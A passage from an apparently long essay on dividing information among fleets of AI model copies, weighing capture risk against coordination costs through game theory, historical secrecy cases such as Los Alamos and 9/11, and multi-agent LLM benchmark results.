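With the original numbers and d below 1, one stable outcome has only those two messages. Headquarters then stays silent half the time instead of a third, because a vague message is less often worth the risk of sending it. Copies with the same aim can send exact messages and believe them.

Groups whose members all want the same thing can also do without discipline. A leader who cannot persuade an operative may threaten him, but the threat works only if the operative minds the punishment enough and believes the leader would carry it out. In Shapiro's model, threats also fail when punishment is too easy, because a leader who would replace obedient operatives as readily as disobedient ones gives nobody a reason to obey.

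Some disagreements in covert groups arise because members interpret the same information differently. In 1999 a leader of the Indonesian group Jemaah Islamiyah ordered one of its regional commands to send fighters to Ambon. According to Shapiro, both sides had the same information, but the command resisted for several months because it considered the conflict there political, not religious. AI instances with the same weights should have fewer disputes like this, though their different contexts could still lead them to interpret an order differently.

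### Choosing alike and choosing differently

Human partners who cannot talk can sometimes coordinate by guessing what the other will do. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that they tend to pick whatever stands out, which he called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who win a prize only if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs of answers win, but people often succeed by choosing 1, 50 or 100. If copies are much better at this than people, a fleet might need far fewer messages than the headquarters in Shapiro's model.

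Copies of one model are much better than people at choosing the same answer as an unseen partner. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. When the goal was to match the partner's answer, two copies of one model agreed 72% of the time on average, against 31% for two people. Two different models agreed 53% of the time, so a fleet that runs several models to limit the damage from capture would give up part of this advantage.

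The same likeness is a problem when partners need to act differently. When asked to avoid each other's answers, two people still gave the same answer about 4% of the time, while two copies of a model did so 27% of the time. The rate was 11% for DeepSeek-R1 and 93% for Gemma 3 27B. Without randomness, copies with the same input would give the same answer every time.

Choosing at random helps copies of a model avoid giving the same answer, though models are not especially good at it. When Ballestero and colleagues told each copy to list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, two copies still chose the same one 12% of the time. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy had little effect on average, although models without step-by-step reasoning got better at avoiding each other's answers.

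In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry in games with numerical payoffs. They told each copy that the other players ran the same model, and each copy chose once, without exchanging messages. A score of +1 meant the best joint outcome, −1 the worst, and 0 the result of a poor Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no player can do better by changing only its own. Several small open models scored below −0.5 in games that reward players for choosing differently. Two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better in these games, so copies do not always fail at them.

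Models did worse in bigger groups. In games between two teams of two or three copies, most of the 11 open models' scores fell below zero once each copy had three options. The researchers did not run the frontier models on the team games because of the cost. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports that groups of ten agents running Qwen3 usually got stuck in a guessing task. They kept overcorrecting, alternating between guesses that were too high and too low, and never divided into complementary roles. The agents often mentioned this oscillation in their written reasoning.

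Serial numbers could send two search vehicles into different valleys, and they can also divide larger groups. Suppose headquarters announces that ten of the hundred vehicles in a valley should leave. If each leaves with a probability of one in ten, about ten will go, though it could easily be seven or thirteen. If the vehicles have consecutive serial numbers and those ending in 7 leave, exactly ten will go. But somebody has to think of the rule before the vehicles lose contact.

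Compartments can also make it harder for copies to choose the same option, because what stands out to a copy depends on how its briefing describes the options. Aharon and colleagues found that models from one family coordinated better with each other, but that longer reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on its list, whose order the researchers had shuffled. Two copies that did this would choose alike only if they had the same list in the same order, and copies in different compartments may not.

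### A fact that only one copy has

In most of these experiments, every player had the same information. In a compartmentalized fleet, the harder cases arise when one copy has a fact that another needs.

Suppose headquarters knows whether a bridge is safe and a field unit does not. The unit can reason exactly as headquarters does, so it knows that it should cross if the bridge is safe and go round if it isn't. But its context is the same in both cases, so it will act the same way in both and be wrong in one. Thinking for longer will not help, and neither will simulating headquarters on its own computer, because the simulation would also lack the report about the bridge. The unit can make a better guess if it has evidence of its own, such as fresh tracks on the far bank, but the improvement comes from that evidence rather than from its likeness to headquarters.

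*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) distinguishes distributed knowledge from common knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact follows from what its members know together. If a search vehicle knows that a bridge is damaged, and a planner knows that a convoy will cross it tonight, then the fleet has distributed knowledge that the convoy is in danger, though no single copy knows this. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses point out that when processors share one memory and base all their knowledge on it, any distributed knowledge is also common knowledge. When each has its own memory, the group can have distributed knowledge of a fact that is not common knowledge. An ideal open fleet is close to the shared-memory case, and designers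 who add compartments deliberately move the fleet away from it.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested a small game of this kind. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog. The other, Bob, guesses which it is, and the pair gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on or off a light that Bob sees, without losing points. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall, so that Bob sees the animal himself. Either player can instead end the game for a point or less.

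With no signal, Bob's guess earns nothing on average. A light with an agreed meaning would earn the full 10 points, but strangers have not agreed whether "on" means cat or dog, so they do best to spend points on the wall and settle for 5.

Identical copies might do better than strangers here. If both find it natural that "on" means cat, they share a code without discussing it. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used that code and coordinated well with itself, but most other models had no consistent code. Playing Alice, GPT-5.2 initially removed the wall in about 75% of cases. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical instance, this fell to about 5%, and it began turning the light on regardless of which animal it saw. It behaved as though being a copy guaranteed a shared code, but Bob couldn't work out the animal from a light that was always on.

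Results for newer models were mixed. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions helped GPT-5.2 in five of nine games and Grok 4.1 Fast in six.

A fleet's operator could more simply write "on means cat" into every briefing, though a captor who reads the briefing could then use the light too. Copies may be able to come up with the code by themselves, and they can certainly store one, but Alice still has to set the light each time she sees an animal.

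### Plans made in advance

The same reasoning applies to whole plans. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) study agents that have one goal and limited contact while they work, such as Mars rovers. They note that such agents can usually share information freely beforehand, so a planner can prepare a joint plan that specifies what each agent should do after every sequence of observations it might make. Two rovers that cannot see each other could then meet as quickly as their uncertain movements allow, without communicating.

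This suits compartments better than one might expect, because each vehicle needs only its own part of the joint plan. The planner can work out the whole plan in the data centre and give each vehicle only its part. An enemy who reads one vehicle learns what that vehicle would do in each case, and perhaps something about why. But when a vehicle meets a situation that the plan does not cover, it needs to know the whole plan to improvise around it.

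Covering every situation is also very hard, because the number of possible plans grows so quickly. Suppose two vehicles each make one of two observations every hour and then take one of two actions. Over three hours, a vehicle can face 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 different histories, so it has 2^14 = 16,384 possible plans, and the pair has about 268 million. Over four hours, the pair has about a billion billion.

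A single agent also has many possible plans, but it can combine everything it has seen into one estimate of the state of the world and plan from there. A member of a team must also consider what its partners may have seen and how they would respond, and the partners' best plan depends on its own.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that planning can be much harder for a team whose members share a goal but have different partial views of the world than for a single agent that sees all of it. The problem is to decide whether any plan can reach a given average reward within a fixed number of steps (fewer steps than the world has states). For the single agent, a computer can solve this in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For two or more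 agents with different partial views, the problem is complete for NEXP, the class of problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it could guess correctly at every step. NEXP provably contains problems with no polynomial-time solution, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in its class, so no algorithm can find the best plan for every such team in polynomial time.

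All the agents in this problem have the same goal, and one planner designs all of their plans. Neither disloyalty nor misunderstanding therefore causes the difficulty, and making the agents copies of one another does not remove it. If the agents could share every observation instantly, with no penalty for communicating, they would face the same problem as a single agent with a partial view, which is still hard but probably much easier.

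Compartmentalized fleets may still perform well. The proof concerns finding the very best plan in the hardest cases, not how much a decent plan would lose, although Goldman and Zilberstein cite a result that even guaranteed approximations can be as hard in the worst case. A fleet also doesn't need the best possible plan to beat an opponent who has the same trouble. Goldman and Zilberstein also identify easier classes of problem. In the simplest, no agent's actions affect what another can do or see, and the team's reward is the sum of individual rewards, so the planner can solve each agent's problem separately. Vehicles that search distant valleys come fairly close to this, unlike a convoy that needs twenty cells to clear one road.

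Goldman and Zilberstein show that when agents can send messages, exchanging observations is enough. An agent does not need to explain its reasoning or announce what it intends to do, because the others can derive that from the joint plan. This gives copies an advantage, since a receiver with the same weights and the same plan can work out the rest from a message as short as "bridge 12 damaged". Compartmentalization reduces that advantage, because a receiver that knows only its own part of the plan has less information to work from.

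### Changing the plan

Copies may need to change a plan made in advance. If they try to do so over an unreliable link, they face the two generals problem. In this problem, two generals have divisions on separate hills and will win only if both attack at the same time, but they can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". The messenger arrives, but A doesn't know that, so A won't risk attacking alone. B realizes this and sends a confirmation. A receives it, but knows that B doesn't know whether it arrived. A can confirm the confirmation, but then A doesn't know whether that message arrived. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) recounts the proof that no number of successful confirmations is enough for the generals to attack.

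Halpern and Moses explained why. If a rule guarantees that neither general ever attacks alone, then whenever they attack, it must be common knowledge that they are attacking. If every message might fail, sending messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge anyway. Generals who would stay put without any messages can therefore never attack if they insist on certainty. They are already perfectly loyal and logical, and they want the same thing, so replacing them with two copies of one model would not change the result.

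Agreeing on the attack beforehand would help. Halpern and Moses mention that information can be common knowledge from the start if designers insert it into processors before they join a system. A thousand vehicles that were all briefed to attack at dawn on Thursday can attack together in radio silence. However, every vehicle then carries the date of the attack, so an enemy who reads any one of their briefings on Wednesday will know when to expect it.

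Reliable links would also help if the vehicles have accurate clocks. Suppose every message is certain to arrive within a second. Fagin and colleagues show that a message that does not state when it was sent still never becomes common knowledge, because the receiver cannot tell exactly when the sender will be sure it has arrived. If both sides use the same clock and the message states its sending time, it becomes common knowledge one second after it was sent. Vehicles with accurate clocks could therefore agree on new plans whenever delivery within a known time is guaranteed, but an enemy with a jammer can remove that guarantee.

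In practice, commanders accept some risk. The generals could aim to attack within an hour of each other, if the enemy is slow enough to react. Or A could send the order several times and attack regardless. If each message has an independent 90% chance of arriving, sending one leaves a 10% risk that A attacks alone, and sending five reduces it to one in 100,000. But if each transmission has a 5% chance of giving the attack away, sending five raises the risk of discovery from 5% to about 23%. Many commanders would probably prefer to send two, which leaves a 1% risk of a lone attack and a risk of discovery of just under 10%.

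## What compartmentalization cost and saved human organizations

Armies, intelligence agencies and covert groups have long withheld information from their own members, and some of the results are on record. These results should be applied to a fleet with some care, because AI copies that share one aim might have avoided the failures caused by boredom, jealousy or disloyalty, but probably not those caused by someone not knowing a fact they needed.

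To learn about leaks in AI fleets from leaks in human organizations, it is more useful to know what a traitor could take than why he took it, because an enemy can read even a loyal AI instance.

### Feynman's computing group

The United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War through the Manhattan Project. Its military head, General Leslie Groves, insisted on strict need-to-know rules, and most workers did not know what they were helping to make. At the Los Alamos laboratory, young soldiers with engineering ability ran IBM punched-card machines that simulated how a bomb would explode, but nobody had told them what the numbers on the cards meant.

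In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described taking over this group and getting permission, through the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, to explain the work to the soldiers. They were excited to learn that they were helping to fight the war, and began to work at night without supervision and invent better methods. By Feynman's account, the group solved three problems in the nine months before his talk and nine in the three months after it.

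Archer (2021) gives less dramatic figures in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* and thinks the talk probably took place in April 1945.

| Account | Before the talk | After the talk | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman | 3 problems in 9 months | 9 in 3 months | 9 times |
| Archer | fewer than 1 a month | 12 in 4 months | more than 3 times |

Both give a rate of three problems a month after the talk, but Feynman's figure for the period before it looks too low. The machines arrived in April 1944, and the group had finished eight simulations by the end of that year, or about 0.9 a month. The rate therefore rose a little more than threefold.

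Other things had changed besides the talk. Faster multiplying machines had come into use in November 1944. Feynman had also recently replaced a supervisor who, as Feynman recalled, neglected the group while setting up a machine to print a table of arctangents that the laboratory already had. And the group had finished no simulations in March 1945, so the following months would probably have looked better even without the talk.

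Much of the gain came from running up to three problems at once. Each problem was a deck of cards that went from machine to machine, leaving the other machines idle. The group gave each problem its own colour and sent the decks round one behind another. Noticing the idle machines didn't require knowing about the bomb. The soldiers had mainly lacked a reason to care, which AI copies with a shared aim would have had from the start.

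Running decks in parallel did not speed up any single problem, and shortly before the first bomb test the physicists needed one result within weeks. Until then, an operator who found a mistake had to go back and repeat the work. But the soldiers noticed that a mistake on one card affected only the neighbouring cards in the next cycle, and spread slowly from there. They could recompute about ten cards around the mistake and put the corrected cards back, which was much faster than rerunning the full deck of fifty. It is hard to see how people only punching unexplained numbers would have come up with this, however keen they were. AI copies would probably have needed the numbers explained too.

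### Uranium at Oak Ridge

A more dangerous episode in Feynman's talk resulted almost entirely from missing information. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was learning to separate the explosive form of uranium from the common one, but the Army didn't let the plant know what Los Alamos knew about the bomb. The physicist Emilio Segrè went there to help with measurements and saw workers wheeling around a tank of uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and they said they would.

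The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and that the plant would never hold that much in pure form. But it did not know that water slows neutrons, and that slow neutrons are far better at keeping a nuclear reaction going. Feynman recalled that in water, perhaps a hundredth as much uranium is enough for a reaction that could kill people nearby. When he inspected the plant, he found a large number of boxes in one room and another large number just behind the wall. Someone responsible for only one of the rooms could easily have thought it safe.

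The officer in charge wanted Feynman to give the plant's engineers safety rules without the physics behind them. Feynman insisted that they could not follow the rules without understanding them, and the officer relented after thinking for five minutes. The engineers then made their own calculations and redesigned the plant.

Everyone involved wanted to avoid an accident, so more loyalty would not have helped. Copies might still have done better, because their weights usually contain general knowledge, such as how neutrons behave in water, which was secret in 1944. But the weights would not contain local facts, such as what is behind a particular wall.

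The secrecy also had benefits. Scientists inside Los Alamos talked fairly freely with each other, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. But most workers at Oak Ridge could not have told a spy how the weapon worked, because they did not know they were working on a bomb.

### Two hijackers and two agencies

In January 2001, an informant shared by the CIA and the FBI recognized Khallad, an al Qaeda operative linked to the bombing of the USS *Cole*, in photographs from a meeting in Kuala Lumpur. This made Khalid al-Mihdhar, who had also been at the meeting, look much more suspicious. But the FBI agent present did not understand the informant's language, and the CIA officer usually did not translate for him because they had little time. The identification went into internal CIA reports that the FBI could not see. The agent and the officer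 were friends, and the 9/11 Commission cites the case to show that such gaps can appear "even when there is mutual goodwill".

On June 11, 2001, an FBI analyst whom the Commission calls "Jane" showed three of the photographs to the New York agents investigating the *Cole* bombing. The agents asked why they had been taken. A CIA analyst at the meeting, "Dave", knew that Mihdhar had an American visa and that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody asked Dave what he knew, and he did not volunteer it. He later said he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Jane had assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers. Two days later Mihdhar received a new visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

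Identical copies could easily make Jane's mistake if, like her, they did not know what rules a silent partner was following.

The search for the two men began in late August. An agent on the *Cole* case wanted to take part, but Jane told him that the rules kept criminal investigators out. She seems to have misunderstood the rules. The agency that had intercepted the relevant messages had approved passing them to him, and he could have searched under his existing case. Instead, the FBI gave the job to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and allowed him 30 days to start. A fleet might avoid this failure, since software can apply a clearly worded permission exactly as written.

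The agencies had also divided the work differently. One CIA official told the Commission that his agency tended to play a "zone defense", while the FBI played "man-to-man". He was following events in Southeast Asia and did not try to find out whether any of the suspects was in the United States, although he had read that they had links to the country. A fleet divided by valley would have the same trouble with a convoy that crosses several valleys.

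Mihdhar and Hazmi were among the hijackers on September 11. Both had used their real names in the United States, and the Commission believes that a better search might have found them. But it adds that even investigators who started on August 23 would have needed luck as well as skill. Withholding information clearly delayed and weakened the search, but nobody can say that sharing it would have prevented the attacks.

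### Need-to-share and the leaks that followed

The 9/11 Commission wanted to replace the "need-to-know" culture with a "need-to-share" one. Agencies would keep their own databases but let other agencies search them, with controls on particular pieces of data instead of on the whole network. The Center for Public Integrity reports that a 2004 law then created a director of national intelligence and a National Counterterrorism Center, and required steps to make agencies share information about terrorism.

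Wider access also meant that one person could take more. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks several hundred thousand documents, including about 250,000 State Department cables. Most of the cables had nothing to do with Iraq, but the State Department had put them on a military network that very many people could use. The State Department responded by disconnecting its cable database from that network, so people with good reasons to read the cables lost access too. The Defense Department restricted copying to discs and portable drives, and in 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to set up programmes to detect insider threats.

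Edward Snowden, who gave journalists a large collection of National Security Agency documents in 2013, was a contractor who had worked there as a system administrator. Administrators do not usually need to read the files on the computers they maintain, but it is hard to let them maintain the computers without also letting them read the files. The agency began to require two people for some sensitive administrative work, and its director planned to replace most of its administrators with automated systems.

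Jack Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, also maintained computer networks. He posted secret documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that his unit had encouraged its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. Feynman had the same idea, but the inspector general concluded that the briefings revealed more than the technicians needed to know and made it less clear who should be looking at what. After the leak, the Pentagon cut the number of people who received some of its most sensitive daily briefings.

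Only Manning's leak resulted fairly directly from the move towards sharing. Snowden and Teixeira got much of their access through their work as computer technicians, whom an agency with strict need-to-know rules would also have needed. Loyal AI copies would presumably not act against their employers' wishes, as all three leakers did, but an enemy who captured a copy with Manning's access would have obtained the same cables.

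The technicians' cases also suggest that a fleet should worry about the copies that search, sort or repair its shared notes. Such a copy usually has to be able to read the notes, unlike a relay for encrypted messages, so an enemy who captured it could read them too.

### Cells that did not know each other's plans

Covert groups have had similar trouble with much smaller secrets. *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones, 2008) describes several cases, including that of the Quebec Liberation Front (FLQ), which wanted an independent Quebec. The FLQ looked like a single organization from outside, but it consisted of groups of friends and relatives with no central leadership.

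In October 1970, the FLQ's Liberation cell kidnapped a British diplomat. The Chenier cell, which apparently knew little about the plan, then kidnapped Quebec's labour minister, Pierre Laporte. This surprised the Liberation cell, which announced that the FLQ would release both hostages if the authorities met two of its demands. The Chenier cell insisted on all of the FLQ's demands and threatened to kill Laporte. Communication became even harder as the cells went further underground, and by the end of the crisis Laporte was dead and the FLQ had lost its popular support.

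The two cells were friendly at the start, so missing information explains much of this. But no one in the FLQ had the authority to decide which demands counted, either. Even if the cells had known each other's plans, they might have disagreed about the terms. Two AI copies with the same briefing would be more likely to choose the same terms, and a fleet could decide beforehand which instance speaks for all of them. Even with both measures, the Liberation cell would not have known that a second kidnapping was coming.

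The network that assassinated Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, in October 1981 was a loose coalition of groups that all wanted an Islamic state, but some favoured a violent coup and others a popular uprising. To avoid leaks and objections, its planners told many local leaders about the plot very late, in some cases only hours before. This left those leaders unprepared for the arrests that followed. The authorities crushed the accompanying insurrection within days and put more than 300 members on trial.

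If AI copies shared the same aim, a planner would have less reason to fear their objections. It might still keep the plan from them in case the enemy captured one, and they would then be as unprepared as the local leaders were. Diverging aims help explain why the human planners kept the plan secret, but the damage came from the local leaders not knowing it.

### How arrests spread through Prosper

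In occupied France, the Special Operations Executive (SOE), a British organization that supported the resistance, worked through separate networks called circuits. WW2 Today's *Secret War* counts nearly a hundred of them before the Liberation. Most were small, but some had several thousand members, and the collapse of a circuit invariably led to dozens or even hundreds of arrests. Prosper, a circuit based in Paris, expanded very quickly and collapsed in the summer of 1943, losing twelve SOE agents and many local members.

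Contacts across the organization's boundaries probably helped the arrests spread. According to Coldspur's *Prosper's Flit*, an essay on a researcher's website, the Paris group met socially too often for its own good. People who meet often can identify each other under interrogation. Prosper's leader also worried that one of his radio operators was sending messages for too many agents in different networks. Such an operator can connect circuits that are supposed to know nothing about each other.

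But the essay puts more of the blame on Henri Déricourt, who organized secret landings for SOE and was in contact with the German security service. Historians still argue about what he gave away and whether anyone betrayed Prosper on purpose. The collapse is therefore not a clean test of what happens when compartments leak.

AI copies do not get lonely as the human agents in Paris did, so a fleet should find it easier to avoid unnecessary meetings. The shared radio operator is a more worrying precedent, because a fleet with few working radio links would also have an incentive to route several cells through one relay. Even if the relay could not read the messages, it could still identify the cells it was serving.

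Prosper's growth mattered too. With 100 equal compartments, an enemy who captures one of a fleet's 1,000 instances gets 1% of the valuable context. Now suppose that one compartment has grown to 208 instances, while the other 99 have eight each, and that each holds context in proportion to its size. A random capture then gives the enemy an average of

0.208² + 99 × 0.008² ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. The fleet still has 100 compartments, but the largest one is both the most likely to lose an instance and the worst one to lose it from.

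### Slow messages and weak strategy

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones drew on cases like these to argue that loose covert networks are less quick, adaptable and good at learning than people commonly believe. Without a central directory, a member who needs a fact has to ask neighbours, who ask their own neighbours until someone finds it or gives up. A directory would make the search easy, but it would also be a security risk. Cells tend to learn only from their own experience, and a covert group can't safely write down everything its members have learned.

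Strategy suffers for similar reasons. Local groups can duplicate each other's work, leave important tasks undone, or choose tactics that help themselves more than the wider cause. In the 1880s, for example, the police kept arresting couriers who smuggled a banned German anarchist newspaper to its readers. An anarchist in London proposed a small, trusted commission to take over the smuggling. Rival leaders on the continent thought a centre in London would make them more vulnerable. Nobody had the authority to decide, and the arrests continued.

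Some of these problems come from human nature or conflicting interests. When police in Montreal seized a drug network's shipments over two years, its members blamed each other and took reckless risks to repair their reputations. A former smuggler said that sophisticated codes soon led to "disastrous misunderstandings", so he had always made the purpose of his business calls obvious. AI copies should have much less trouble with reputations and codes. They would still be slow to search from neighbour to neighbour over poor radio links, and a cell would still miss lessons that never reached it.

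However, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones mainly compared loose networks with hierarchies, and an organization can have both a strong centre and strict compartments. They point out that al-Qaida's leaders closely supervised its most successful attacks, including those of September 11, from Afghanistan. Yet the September 11 pilots had few ties to other people in the United States. The group that bombed trains in Madrid in 2004 was more independent and had to look for supplies and recruits locally, which brought it into contact with several police informants.

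The pilots could carry out a complicated plan without a wide circle of contacts, which gives some support to the view that compartments need not reduce coordination much. But others had prepared the plan well in advance, so the attacks are weak evidence of how well such a group could change its plan. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones also note that a covert group that centralizes to become more capable becomes easier to target. A fleet's planner would create the same problem.

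### Why one trade-off may not fit every network

The sociologist Nick Crossley doubts that secrecy and efficiency trade off in one simple way. He writes that early researchers tended to assume the need to avoid detection would push covert networks into particular shapes. Later studies found that the shapes varied, because groups chose different ways to stay secret, worked under different conditions and could not easily build the networks they had planned.

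Crossley distinguishes a network's centralization from its density, the share of possible links between members that exist. A dense network gives an informant access to many people, but its members can also watch each other and enforce security rules. In a sparse network, each member can betray only a few others, but resources move slowly and people are freer to ignore the rules. A decentralized network hides its leaders better but needs more exchanges to move the same information, and each exchange is one the police may notice. Adding boundaries can therefore make a network both less efficient and less secure.

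Some groups do behave roughly as the simple account predicts. Crossley cites research suggesting that the British suffragettes' network became sparser as they became more militant. The Provisional IRA had less success when it tried to organize itself into cells in the early 1970s, because members of different cells often already knew each other.

His objection seems stronger for people than for copies. A fleet's operator can decide which instances may communicate, and can start new ones that have never heard of the others. If the operator divided an open fleet into cells, the copies would at first have the IRA's problem, since each would remember what it had learned about the rest. A reset would solve this but would also erase their other experience. The simple models may therefore describe fleets better than the human groups that inspired them. But Crossley also warns that a network's shape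 doesn't automatically have the expected effects when its members are intelligent and can adapt, which applies to AI instances too.

### Which cases become known

Failures to share information leave much better evidence than successes in keeping it secret. After a disaster, a commission may spend years working out who knew what. But when a spy learns nothing useful because he lacked access, often nobody finds out that a leak was prevented.

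Suppose, as a made-up example, that compartments prevent 20 disasters and cause 10. If investigators describe all 10 failures but only two of the successes, compartments will appear to cause five times as many disasters as they prevent, although they prevent twice as many as they cause. Leaks such as Manning's partly correct this impression by showing what can happen without a boundary, but we can't calculate the rate of either leaks or failures from a list of famous ones.

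For covert groups, the bias may be in the opposite direction. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones cite the political scientist Miles Kahler, who observed that successful networks are much easier to spot than failed ones. A group whose cells never managed to coordinate may have left no trace. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones chose prominent networks that had achieved some success, because these should be the most likely to have the advantages that other writers claimed. They still found serious coordination problems, which suggests that the problems are real. But these cases don't show how often such problems occur, or how much they were due to secrecy rather than to quarrels, poor leadership and the police.

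## What teams of AI agents lose when information is divided

Experiments can avoid the bias that arises because only some cases become known. Researchers repeatedly give the same task to one AI agent that has all the facts and to a team of agents that each have some of them. The difference between the success rates measures how much dividing the information reduced success. Several groups have run such experiments since 2025, mostly with teams of identical copies.

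In most of these experiments, the agents could tell each other anything. A compartmentalized fleet would not allow that, so it might lose more than these teams did. But companies had trained the models mainly to work alone, so later models might lose less.

### Larger teams lose more

In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the data for 30 kinds of computing problem among teams of 2 to 100 copies of the same model. They tested three open models: DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. Every copy knew what the problem was and had to submit the complete answer. Depending on the run, the copies could send direct messages, broadcast to the whole team or leave files in a shared folder.

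Some problems are easy to divide. To find the largest of many numbers, each copy can report the largest in its own share, and one copy can compare the reports. To compute a running total, each copy mostly needs a figure from its neighbour. Sorting a long list is harder to divide, because any copy may need numbers from any other.

The table gives results for GPT-OSS-120B. A team's success rate is the share of its copies that submitted the right answer, and the loss is how far that rate falls below a single agent's, as a percentage of the single agent's rate. On the hardest problems, for example, a single agent succeeded 80% of the time and pairs averaged 41%, so the loss is 1 − 41/80, or 49%.

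| Type of problem | One agent, data for 2 | Team of 2 | Loss | One agent, data for 50 | Team of 50 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting results | 97% | 82% | 15% | 33% | 18% | 46% |
| Working with neighbours | 90% | 62% | 31% | 30% | 6% | 80% |
| Everyone may need everyone | 80% | 41% | 49% | 27% | 0% | 100% |

The problems grew with the team, and even a single agent given all fifty shares of the data solved only 27% of the hardest ones. The 100% loss is therefore a fall of 27 percentage points, less than the 39 points that pairs lost. The scoring is also strict, since a team of fifty would score 2% if only one copy got the right answer, although a fleet often needs only its planner to have it.

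The most common failure was stopping too soon, which happened in 37% of the runs that Liu and colleagues analysed. One copy in a team of 100 submitted its answer after contacting only 28 others. In other runs the copies settled on different answers, or had all the data but miscalculated. Sometimes one copy took on the job of collecting everyone's results. This worked well on easy problems but did harm on the hardest ones, because the collector received more data than it could handle. A fleet's planner could also receive too much data.

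Giving every copy access to a shared folder did not solve this. None of the three models did best with the folder, and DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 32% of the time with it, compared with 40% when copies broadcast their messages.

### Two copies with half a map each

An agent that receives its facts in pieces may do worse than one that receives them whole, even when it works alone. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) separated this effect from the effect of teamwork by testing 32 models on six-by-six mazes in three conditions. In the first, one agent saw the whole map. In the second, one agent saw two versions of the map with different squares hidden, which together showed everything. In the third, two copies of the model got one version each and had to agree on every move, with up to 50 turns to talk.

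About a third of the models did clearly worse with two partial maps than with a full one. Nearly all of them did worse in pairs than alone.

In one of these conversations, a copy of Grok 3 gave the row before the column when it described a square, and the other copy assumed that the column came first. So copies with the same weights may still misunderstand each other's messages, although the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower for identical copies than for mixed pairs.

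Better models tended to prevent such mix-ups at the start. OpenAI's o3 opened by setting out a coordinate system, giving its starting position and asking for the squares it could not see. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of weaker models that then continued without it. o3 had seen only half of the map when it wrote the message, so the message could not contain the route. A fleet could put a similar agreement about maps and names into every briefing, and an enemy who read that agreement would learn very little about any operation.

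Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended the comparison to 11 models and 32 puzzles that a single agent can usually solve. Their "tax" is the average score of one agent with the whole puzzle, minus the average score of two copies with half of it each. They traced failures to four stages of the conversation. If two copies with half a road map each had to plan a route, the failures might look like this:

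1. Grounding: one copy reports that a road is open, though neither map shows it.
2. Querying: neither copy asks the other about a junction that is missing from its own map.
3. Integration: they choose a route before they have put the two halves together.
4. Re-derivation: one copy proposes a route, and the other accepts it without tracing it.

Most failed conversations went wrong at two or more stages, and skipping integration was the best single predictor of a large loss. Adding one instruction to the prompt for each of the four stages recovered about 38% of the loss, with a wide uncertainty range of roughly 24% to 52%. Part of the loss therefore seems to come from habits that an operator can change without retraining the model.

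The loss also shrank steadily as models became more capable. The weakest models lost about half their solo score. Pairs of GPT-5 averaged 0.93 out of 1, so they lost at most 0.07.

A fleet that runs several models to limit the damage from capture would sometimes have to pair a strong model with a weak one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.73 together, which is closer to the 0.87 scored by two copies of Sonnet than to the 0.35 scored by two copies of nano.

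### Facts that nobody brings up

An agent with half a map can see which squares are missing, but sharing is harder when nobody knows that anything is missing. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", tasks in which the facts everyone has point to a wrong choice. The group can find the right one only by combining facts that individual members hold.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces 65 such tasks for AI agents. In one, four agents must choose a hill or one of two towns as a refuge. All of them know that one town has well-stocked hotels and lies across a bridge. Only one agent knows that the river's level is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact is very alarming without the other.

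The researchers did not tell the agents that their facts differed. Across 15 models, teams of three or four chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67% for teams and 98% for a single agent with all the facts.

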